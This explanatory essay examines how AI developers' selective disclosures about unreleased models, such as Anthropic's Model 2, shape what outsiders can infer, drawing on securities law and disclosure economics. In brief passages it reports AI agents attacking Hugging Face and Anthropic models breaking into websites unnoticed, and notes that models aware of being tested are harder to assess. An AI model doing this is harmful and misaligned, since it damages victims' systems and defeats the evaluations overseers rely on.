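# Selection effects in AI developers' voluntary disclosures about unreleased models

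## What outsiders can learn about an unreleased model

AI developers train more models than they release. Their staff use some of the unreleased models internally, and the public learns about these models mostly from the developers themselves. For example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described an unreleased model called "Model 2" in its *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026. Anthropic wrote that its staff used Model 2 heavily, that it was somewhat more capable than the company's top model, Mythos 5, and that the company had no plans to release it, but outsiders could not test these claims.

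Outsiders could not settle why Anthropic was keeping Model 2 to itself. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company said it trains "many different exploratory versions of models" that it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Others gave different reasons. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributed the decision to worries about cybersecurity and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). The Spanish technology site Xataka reported in *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* that the model was too powerful to release. Neither reason appears in the statement to Axios. Xataka also reported that Anthropic had skipped some of its usual tests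 for Model 2 because it planned no release. That fits Anthropic's explanation better, since a company that held a model back out of fear would presumably have tested it more.

### What counts as unreleased

An *unreleased model* is one that a developer has built but not made generally available. The category has a blurry boundary because a few chosen outsiders may have access. For example, in a system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results), Anthropic presented one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners, so it counts as unreleased even though anyone can use Fable 5.

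A model's unreleased status can also be temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounted that Anthropic first judged Mythos-level models too disruptive for more than a handful of organizations, then released Fable 5 less than three months later. Outsiders may be able to test a claim in June that they could not test in April, unless the public version's safeguards interfere, as they do with claims about hacking ability.

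*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company for real work such as coding, research or producing training data. Researchers disagree about whether the term covers models that customers can also use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for systems that a developer makes available exclusively to itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose work materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too, because the narrower definition would leave out models that are on sale but also do safety-critical work inside the company.

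The wider definition is more useful here because a model can be unreleased without being deployed much. Anthropic's August document also covers a "Model 1", roughly on the level of the earlier Mythos Preview, which the company does not expect to deploy widely, either internally or externally.

### Disclosures and the rules behind them

A *voluntary disclosure* is information that a developer publishes without being legally required to. Much of what Anthropic puts in its risk reports is voluntary. The company writes them under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change. The contents list of the August document includes changes to the dates that risk reports cover and to the scope of redactions. The August document covers events up to July 15, so anything that happened in the month before publication could be missing even if nobody decided to hide it.

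A developer's *disclosure rule* is its policy on which results to publish and which to withhold. The rule may be partly written down. In a risk report under version 3 of its policy, for example, Anthropic said it redacts text that would raise the risk of misuse, and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit of publishing it. Its technical staff and some external reviewers can read the full version, and the company asks the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave the text it had redacted to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

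The unwritten part of a disclosure rule is harder for outsiders to learn because omissions, unlike redactions, are invisible unless someone with the full record points them out. This happened once with the August document, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal files and asked it to assess the text's honesty. The model's review, which Anthropic published, called the text mostly candid but objected that it left out the single most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Readers of the public version therefore know that an incident is missing, but not what it was.

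METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) objects to laboratories developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. It acknowledges that transparency sometimes reduces security and does not ask laboratories to publish everything, but it does ask them to publish their policies, including how they would disclose dangerous capabilities. This is close to asking for the disclosure rule itself, which can help readers interpret a company's announcements more than another announcement would.

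### The coin-flipper

A *selection effect* is the error that arises when the process that determines what people observe favours some outcomes over others. Suppose someone flips a coin in sets of ten, films every set, and posts only one film, in which all ten flips came up heads. The film is genuine, but a viewer who takes it for a typical set will conclude that the coin has two heads, because a fair coin gives ten heads in a row only once in 1,024 sets on average.

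What this viewer has left out is the films that stayed on the phone. After 1,000 sets with a fair coin, the chance of having at least one such film to post is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1023}{1024}\right)^{1000}\approx 62\%,$$

and after 5,000 sets it is about 99%. A two-headed coin would have supplied the film on the first try. So if the flipper has been at it for 5,000 sets, the film appears almost regardless of which coin is in use, and it says next to nothing about the coin. Had the flipper made one set only, and promised beforehand to post it whatever happened, the very same film would have been strong evidence of a trick.

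The number of sets is the *denominator*, meaning the number of attempts, models or tests from which a developer picked a published result. Developers seldom disclose it. Outsiders can learn from Anthropic's remark about "many different exploratory versions" that Model 2 has a denominator, but not how large it is.

Some results, though, are so improbable without the claimed ability that no plausible amount of selection could have produced them. If the film showed forty heads in a row, for example, even 5,000 sets of forty flips with a fair coin would have only about a 1 in 220 million chance of producing it. A viewer who dismissed that film because the flipper "only posts the good ones" would be making as bad a mistake as the viewer who took ten heads at face value.

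Unlike the coin flipper, who always wants the coin to look special, a developer may sometimes prefer that rivals or regulators underestimate its models. Selective disclosure for that purpose would make the public record understate what the models can do, so discounting whatever the company says is not a safe rule either.

### How far outsiders can check

Developers disclose things about unreleased models in half a dozen forms. The table orders them roughly from the least checkable to the most.

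| Form of disclosure | What an outsider can check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Remark by an executive or employee | That the person made it | Whatever lies behind it |
| Teaser demo (a sample of a model's output) | The sample | The samples that looked worse |
| Risk report or system card | Consistency, and the parts that outside reviewers confirm | Internal records and omitted incidents |
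| Benchmark score (a result on a standard test) | The test, if it is public, and the score once others can run the model | Unpublished scores and the number of attempts |
| Incident report | The parts that a victim or other witness also recorded | Incidents without a witness |
| Checkable result, such as a proof or a software flaw | The whole result, without any access to the model | Failed attempts and human help |

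The middle rows could be in either order. A benchmark score for a model that outsiders can't run is hardly better evidence than a remark until the model is released, and even then people may be testing a different version. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, looked into why some observers thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the published benchmark runs had used an early version from an internal checkpoint (a copy saved during development), which was close to GPT-5.5. The partners Anthropic gave access to received a much stronger version from April. The sceptics' numbers were accurate for the early version but led them to underestimate the later one.

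System cards are long and specific, so outsiders can catch more errors in them, though perhaps fewer than the length suggests. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview the day after publishing it. One correction concerned findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had its own report to compare with the card. Another removed a quotation that the card attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone without access to Anthropic's records would probably have missed the second error.

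Checking also protects against false claims far better than against selective disclosure. A mathematician can confirm every line of a proof without knowing whether the model found it on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. This is why even the last row of the table has an entry in the right-hand column.

### Other ways for facts to get out

The International AI Safety Report said in 2025, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Developers choose to disclose some of what is known, but facts also get out through legal duties, outside testers, leaks and victims of incidents, and each of these channels is selective in its own way.

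Laws affect which topics developers report on and who sees the reports. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public.

Outside testers see only what a developer lets them see, though that can be a lot. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It had no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but wrote that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk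 was very low. Someone who read only the February report would not have seen METR's assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic body that can request an external review, had not requested one for the August report.

When a victim reports an attack by an AI system, the report can lead indirectly to news about another company's unreleased model. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems on July 16, 2026. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, this prompted Anthropic to review its old evaluations, and the company discovered that its models had broken into real websites on three occasions without anyone there noticing. One of those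 models was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Victims can only report behaviour that leaves traces on their machines, so outsiders won't learn this way about a model that misbehaves entirely within its developer's network.

What a leak reveals depends on accident or on the leaker's motives. The public learned of Mythos in March 2026 from a data leak reported by Fortune (2026). The leaked document was a draft blog post that already had headings and a publication date. It revealed the model's existence ahead of schedule, but the company had already chosen and polished its contents for the public, which made it a different sort of evidence from raw test logs.

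News coverage then selects again from what developers disclose. Anthropic also disclosed in August that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to provide feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document and noted that most of the coverage had led with the misalignment rating. A person who followed the story through headlines could easily have missed the filter failure.

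### The question

An outsider has to decide what to believe about the model, given what the developer said and could have said.

Anthropic described Model 2 as a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic would have reported a larger jump just as plainly, outsiders can infer a rough upper limit on Model 2's capabilities. They learn much less if it would have played down a larger jump or left the model out. Outsiders can't tell from the text which Anthropic would have done, so they have to estimate it.

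Mowshowitz made such an estimate openly. He found the August document moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit them all. His conclusion combines a guess about how many problems exist with a guess about how many Anthropic would admit to. The incident that Mythos 5 identified as missing from the text counts somewhat against the second guess, even though Anthropic printed the complaint. A reader who gave the omission more weight could finish the 186 pages more worried than before.

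## What developers gain and lose by speaking

The number of problems a developer admits to depends partly on how much each admission would hurt it. A public statement reaches every audience at once, so one that pleases investors may also alarm a senator or spur on a rival. The table shows how six audiences' reactions tend to affect a developer that discloses an impressive result, a safety problem or a large *capability lead*, which is how far its best internal model is ahead of its own released models or of its rivals. A plus means the reaction usually helps the developer, a minus means it usually hurts, and ± means the arguments or the evidence point both ways.

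| Audience | Impressive result | Safety problem | Large capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | + | ± | + |
| Customers | + | − | ± |
| Recruits and staff | + | ± | + |
| Rivals | − | ± | − |
| Regulators and courts | ± | ± | − |
| The public | ± | − | − |

The signs are judgements, and they leave out size. One angry regulator can outweigh thousands of pleased customers.

### Investors

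Investors like impressive models because new models bring in money. In the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI similarly told investors that its growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

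Large sums were at stake in 2026. Fortune (2026) valued Anthropic at around $380 billion in April, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gave an estimate of $965 billion for May. The November IPO raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), which also put chief executive Dario Amodei's net worth at $19.8 billion at the offer price. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, a 10% move in the share price changes his wealth by about $2 billion. Investors can't easily outvote him and his co-founders, who collectively control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors influence the company mostly through the share price and its need for capital.

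Critics often point to timing. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) predicted in March that Anthropic and OpenAI would time the release of their strongest models to suit their IPOs. In early June, Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft IPO papers and, the same week, published a post warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. Fortune (2026) reported the two events together.

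Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that an Anthropic mathematician claimed on November 20 to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had set the offer price for its share sale two days earlier. Coincidences like this are weak evidence that a company timed an announcement to suit a sale. A company that announces something notable every two weeks will have an announcement within a week of any date a critic picks. A record of someone moving the announcement to suit the sale would be much better evidence.

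How safety problems affect investors is disputed. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But the reported valuations seem to have changed little in response to safety news. In early October, after a summer in which every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents, prospective buyers still thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. The Paypers reported that buyers cut this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and then to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a day. Any effect of the incidents was hard to see next to the effects of revenue and the state of the market, but investors may not have ignored them, since the valuation might otherwise have been higher.

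### Customers and staff

Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, news that a model misbehaved loses its developer sales. Customers also dislike some safeguards. After they complained that Anthropic's models refused legitimate requests, the company released versions in September that, by its own count, made 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

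Disclosing a capability lead in an unreleased model suggests to customers that the developer will be a good supplier next year, but it also gives them a reason to wait, because they can't buy that model now. A customer who heard about Mythos in April and put off a contract would have had Fable 5 as an option by June.

Many staff own shares, so they react partly as investors. Anthropic's IPO was set to make thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper. Staff reaction to safety problems also depends on what the company does next. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused some of its work in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed several senior people who had already left, including the head of safety systems. Admitting a problem may therefore help a company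 keep staff if it also responds credibly.

Recruits know less about a developer than its staff do. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a public warning, had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety, according to the news site The State of AI. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to follow its staff's values because it wants to retain talent, and that nobody knows what it would do when it matters most. This pressure favours disclosures that make the company look conscientious. But staff can check some of those disclosures against what they see at work, so an outright lie is riskier than an omission.

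### Rivals

Rivals can use almost anything a developer discloses about its progress. Charnock and colleagues point out that details about computing power could reveal a new training run well before release, and that news of a large shift in computing power to internal use could make competitors feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. A developer that fears this has a reason to understate its lead or keep quiet about it, even when disclosing it would please investors.

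Stix and colleagues argue that leading companies may "taper down" outside deployment for competitive gain. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a model that can do some of their work helps its owner build the next model sooner, and the leading company can extend its lead. Selling the model would bring in revenue but also take up computing power and let rivals use the model in their own research. At some point, the model could be worth more to the company if kept for internal use than if sold.

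The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That gives it a strong motive to use its best models internally. But Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, and it needs paying customers to cover that. It released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. So far the incentive to release seems stronger, at least for models the company can sell. Model 2 fits Stix and colleagues' argument only loosely, since Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions.

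Rivals can use a developer's safety problem to win over nervous customers. But Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer therefore also gains when its competitors learn from its mistakes. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own old evaluations. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted that either company fully understands the other's safety practices and warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

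Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements, and publish summaries or delay publishing the rest. This would reduce the harm from rivals but would leave the public with less information than the auditors have.

### Governments and the public

Whether an impressive result helps or hurts a developer with regulators depends on the field. A new proof threatens nobody, but a record score on hacking tasks is also evidence about how dangerous the model is. Governments can react forcefully. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay in a personal newsletter, says that the US federal government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models on June 12, 2026. An unreleased model with a large lead also worries officials because they can't see what the company is doing with it.

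Admitting a safety problem invites scrutiny and may supply evidence for a later lawsuit, but it can also earn trust. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures give outsiders a record to check later claims against, so a company that publishes them can reassure governments better than one that publishes nothing. They concede that some facts, such as a model working with little human oversight, may alarm regulators however the company words them. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer developers access to energy and better security in exchange for information about internal systems.

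The public can't offer developers a similar bargain. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that populist discontent with AI was growing and that Democrats were paying attention to it. Uneasy people may see an impressive result as a threat to their jobs or safety, although others will welcome it as a step towards a cure or a cheaper service. Most people would probably find less to like in news of a safety problem, or of a private company pulling far ahead with a model they can't use.

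### Warnings that double as advertisements

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also implies that the model is very powerful. Fortune wrote in April that withholding Mythos could benefit a company preparing an IPO, and recalled that OpenAI had initially held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that it could produce convincing fake text. The State of AI described Anthropic's willingness to name the danger as part of its brand.

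Sceptics have also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos widely. The leaked draft announcement gives this some support. According to The Decoder, it described the model as very expensive to serve and said Anthropic was working to make it more efficient before any general release. The draft also gave a security reason for going slowly. Both reasons could be true, and a company with two reasons can emphasize the one that sounds better.

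Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but also, as Wang and Soni reported, that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. Earlier in September it had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, but readers don't know how typical that week was.

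*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic kept one of its safety positions in spring 2026 even though doing so hurt the company. A company that issued warnings purely as marketing would presumably have dropped the position. This is a fair point against the crudest version of the criticism, but it doesn't show that every warning was free of commercial motives.

A warning can also support a call for regulation, and the leading company may not mind a slowdown that applies to everyone, because it would keep its lead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The Effective Altruism Forum post, however, complains that Anthropic consistently opposes the kinds of regulation that would slow everyone down. If that is right, Anthropic's warnings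 are unlikely to be simply a bid for strict rules.

The tone of OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer 2026 fits the idea that a coming share sale makes a company sound more commercial. In August OpenAI paused some model work while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, which Axios called "a bit of a script flip". On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, while Anthropic advertised models that would refuse less. Anthropic was then perhaps a week from publishing its prospectus, by Axios' estimate, and OpenAI was at an earlier stage. But OpenAI also had to explain the recent Hugging Face attack and a more alarming model, so comparing the two companies can't show whether the share sale caused the difference in tone.

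### Selling shares under US law

US securities law affects what a company says around an IPO, and when. The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC may treat publicity that raises investors' interest as an offer. After filing, the company may make offers, but written ones generally have to follow the rules for a prospectus until the SEC declares the registration effective.

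Rule 135 makes an exception for a company announcing a planned offering, if it sticks to a short list of facts. Anthropic used it in June, in a notice of two short paragraphs that mentions no AI model. Rule 169 makes another exception for factual business information that a company regularly releases to people such as customers, but it doesn't cover forecasts. A developer that always publishes benchmark scores with its releases can therefore keep doing so fairly safely, but a sudden claim about what next year's model will do is riskier. Despite the limits, Anthropic published both its August risk report and Amodei's essay between its confidential submission and its public filing on October 26.

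The law also forces companies to disclose some information. When the public filing appeared without full accounts for the third quarter, some people accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz disagreed, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and he expected the figures in the next amendment. Anthropic did report them before it sold any shares, and they included an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter, according to The Business Times. Anthropic had little choice, because SEC rules treat accounts as stale after about 135 days, and the June accounts were 141 days old when the SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, as CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reported. No such deadline applies to results from an unreleased model.

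The prospectus passages about unreleased models that journalists quoted are general. Anthropic wrote that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. It added that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training that may go unnoticed until after deployment, and that models' awareness of being tested limits its ability to assess them. An investor would learn from these passages that internal models carry risks, but not how capable any particular model is.

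The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Length is a poor measure of candour here because investors will find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about. Still, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and had the same incentive, used only 38 pages. Journalists compared the prospectus with those of other companies and found it startling that it mentioned existential risk at all. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot" compared with what people at the company say elsewhere, such as safety researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade.

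### Half-truths and silence

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes a company's other statements misleading. In Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company could violate the second prohibition by saying nothing.

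A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, and an international shipping rule threatened to reduce demand for it. Moab, an investor, sued because Macquarie had not disclosed how much of the subsidiary's business depended on the fuel. Moab argued that the omission was fraud because SEC rules (Item 303, which covers known trends) required the disclosure. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Macquarie. According to Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024), the part of the antifraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

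Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, a law firm's commentary, relays the Court's definition of a pure omission as silence when nothing about the situation gives it "any particular meaning". A half-truth is an accurate statement that leaves out something that would change its meaning. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says that he had dessert.

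For a developer with shareholders, a partial account of an unreleased model can be legally riskier than no account. Suppose a listed AI developer's internal model failed an important safety test. If the company says nothing about its internal models, shareholders probably can't sue under this part of the rule, even if the failure later wipes out much of the company's value. If it announces that "our models passed our safety tests" and means only the released ones, shareholders have part of a case, but they would still have to prove that the failure mattered to investors and that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

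Silence still has legal limits. The SEC can enforce its disclosure rules even where private investors can't. As Faegre Drinker, another law firm, noted, the Court also contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which makes a company liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. The protection for pure omissions therefore doesn't extend to IPO filings. But the SEC's forms have no specific item for unreleased models. A company would have to mention one only under a general heading, such as material risks or known trends, and its own lawyers first judge whether it belongs there.

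## What economic theory says about silence

US law often lets a company keep quiet about an unreleased model, but economists have argued that silence shouldn't help it much, because a sensible audience will assume the worst. In theory, every company except those with the worst news therefore discloses, a result called *unraveling*. This result depends on strict assumptions, all of which fail to some degree for unreleased models. What an outsider can infer from a developer's silence depends on which assumptions fail and how badly.

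### How unraveling works

Suppose a developer has a model whose quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and can either prove it to investors or say nothing. Investors value the model at the quality they expect it to have, and the developer wants the highest possible valuation.

If no developer disclosed, investors would value every model at the average, 50. A developer with a model of quality 80 would lose by keeping quiet, so it would disclose, and so would every other developer with a model above 50. Investors would then know that the silent developers' models are between 0 and 50, and would value them at 25. Developers with models between 25 and 50 would then gain by disclosing, which would lower the value of silence to 12.5. Four more rounds would bring it below 1. Developers and investors can work through these rounds in advance,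 so nobody has to wait for them to happen.

The end point also follows from a line of algebra. If everyone below some cutoff $T$ stays silent, investors value silence at $T/2$. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between disclosing, which gets it $T$, and keeping quiet:

$$T = \frac{T}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 0.$$

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. A seller who truthfully says that the box contains at least six apples must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Grossman deliberately chose the seller with the most reason to mislead, a monopolist that deals with each customer only once, so the result doesn't depend on competition or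 a track record. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't be able to hide a model's flaws by staying silent, even if the model has no equal on the market.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

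### What has to be true

Unraveling all the way to zero requires that:

- the developer can prove what it discloses;
- disclosing costs nothing;
- everyone knows that the developer has the information;
- the audience notices silence and draws the worst conclusion from it;
- the developer wants everyone who is listening to think highly of the model.

Milgrom acknowledged how demanding this is. In his basic version, the buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested but didn't pursue a version in which the amount of data is random and the buyer can't check it.

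Milgrom examined a buyer with limited attention, who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This cherry-picking does not mislead the buyer, who knows how many observations the salesman has. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and publishes the three best scores, 90, 85 and 80. A reader who knows about all 20 tests can conclude that the other 17 scores were 80 or lower, but a reader who has heard of only three tests has no reason to conclude anything about the rest.

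### When disclosure is costly

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory in 1983. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides about that work, Zhu describes the cost as the harm a company suffers when competitors, shareholders or employees use what it has disclosed. Verrecchia assumed that this cost, $c$, is the same for good news and bad.

Investors still value silence at $T/2$, but a developer at the cutoff now gets only $T - c$ by disclosing. It is indifferent when

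$$T - c = \frac{T}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 2c.$$

If disclosing costs 10, every developer whose model has a quality below 20 stays silent, and investors value the silent developers at 10. A developer with a model of quality 15 would be left with 5 after disclosing, so it stays silent and accepts the 10. A developer with a model of quality 30 would be left with 20, so it discloses. Once the cost reaches 50, even the developer of a perfect model gains nothing by disclosing, so nobody does.

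When disclosure has a cost, investors can no longer infer the worst from a developer's silence. The developer may have bad news or, as Zhu puts it, good news that doesn't justify the cost of telling them.

Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides from Stanford University, that disclosure doesn't raise the average valuation, because investors aren't fooled on average. Companies as a group therefore lose whatever they spend on it. In the example, 80% of developers pay 10 each, which leaves the average developer with 42 instead of 50. Developers would be better off if they could all commit to saying nothing. The public might not benefit from that silence, since a disclosure that harms a company by informing its competitors can benefit everyone else.

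A fixed cost of disclosure leads only developers with weak models to stay silent. Explaining why a developer might hide a very strong model requires a cost that rises with the model's strength.

### When rivals are listening too

Suppose rivals hear whatever investors hear, and react (by speeding up their own research, for instance) only if they believe that a model's quality is above 70. Suppose also that the developer loses 60 when they react. A developer that reveals a model of quality 90 then gains 90 from investors but keeps only 30 after rivals react.

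In one possible equilibrium, all the developers above 70 keep quiet, and so do the weak ones. Call the average quality of the silent developers $m$. Developers between $m$ and 70 disclose, because they can beat the value of silence without provoking anyone. The silent group then consists of everyone from 0 to $m$, whose average is $m/2$, and everyone from 70 to 100, whose average is 85. So

$$m = \frac{m\cdot\frac{m}{2} + 30\cdot 85}{m+30} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^2+60m-5100=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx 47.5.$$

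Even the developer of a perfect model would be left with only 40 after disclosing it, compared with 47.5 if it stayed silent. About 39% of the silent developers have a better model than any disclosed model, so an investor who took silence as a sign of weakness would badly underestimate them.

These numbers also allow other equilibria. If investors treated every silent developer as worthless, the strong developers would disclose despite their rivals' reaction. What silence means therefore depends partly on what everyone expects it to mean, and an outsider can't infer it from the developers' incentives alone.

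Economists have studied this problem since at least 1990. Smith summarizes a paper by Wagenhofer from that year, in which another party may harm the company and is more likely to do so after good news. Wagenhofer found equilibria in which the company discloses only middling values, as in the example. Darrough and Stoughton, also in 1990, considered a company that wants to keep a new competitor out of its market. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the company may as well disclose good news to please its investors, and unraveling returns. If the competitor is undecided, the company may withhold good news.

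The leading AI developers already compete hard, so on this argument they should have less to lose by revealing a strong model than a company whose rivals are not yet competing hard. But rivals can still respond by changing how fast they work or what they work on. Smith's most important condition is whether good news for the company is also good news for its competitors. A developer that reveals a lead may convince a rival that catching up is hopeless, in which case it gains with both audiences. But a disclosure about the same model could instead reveal that an expensive training method works, and the rival may then decide to spend more on that method.

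### When there may be nothing to disclose

Companies also have reasons to stay silent that don't involve rivals. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors don't know whether a manager has any information. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay quiet and appear uninformed. Jung and Kwon extended the theory in 1988.

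Let $p$ be the probability that the developer has a result. With probability $1-p$ it has none and must stay silent, and the expected quality of its model is then the ordinary average, 50. If it has a result, it stays silent when the result is below $T$. That happens with probability $p\,T/100$, and the average quality in those cases is $T/2$. A developer at the cutoff is indifferent when $T$ equals the average quality of all the silent developers:

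$$T=\frac{(1-p)\cdot 50+p\,\frac{T}{100}\cdot\frac{T}{2}}{(1-p)+p\,\frac{T}{100}}.$$

Writing $t$ for $T/100$ and clearing the fraction gives

$$p\,t^2+2(1-p)\,t-(1-p)=0,$$

and the positive solution of this quadratic is

$$T=100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

The same algebra gives the share of silent developers that are hiding a result, which is $1-\sqrt{1-p}$.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Cutoff, and average quality of the silent | Share of the silent that are hiding a result |
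|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

Silence does almost no harm to a developer that probably has nothing to report, but the harm grows steadily as outsiders become surer that a result exists. Even when they are 99% sure, the average for silent developers is still noticeably above zero.

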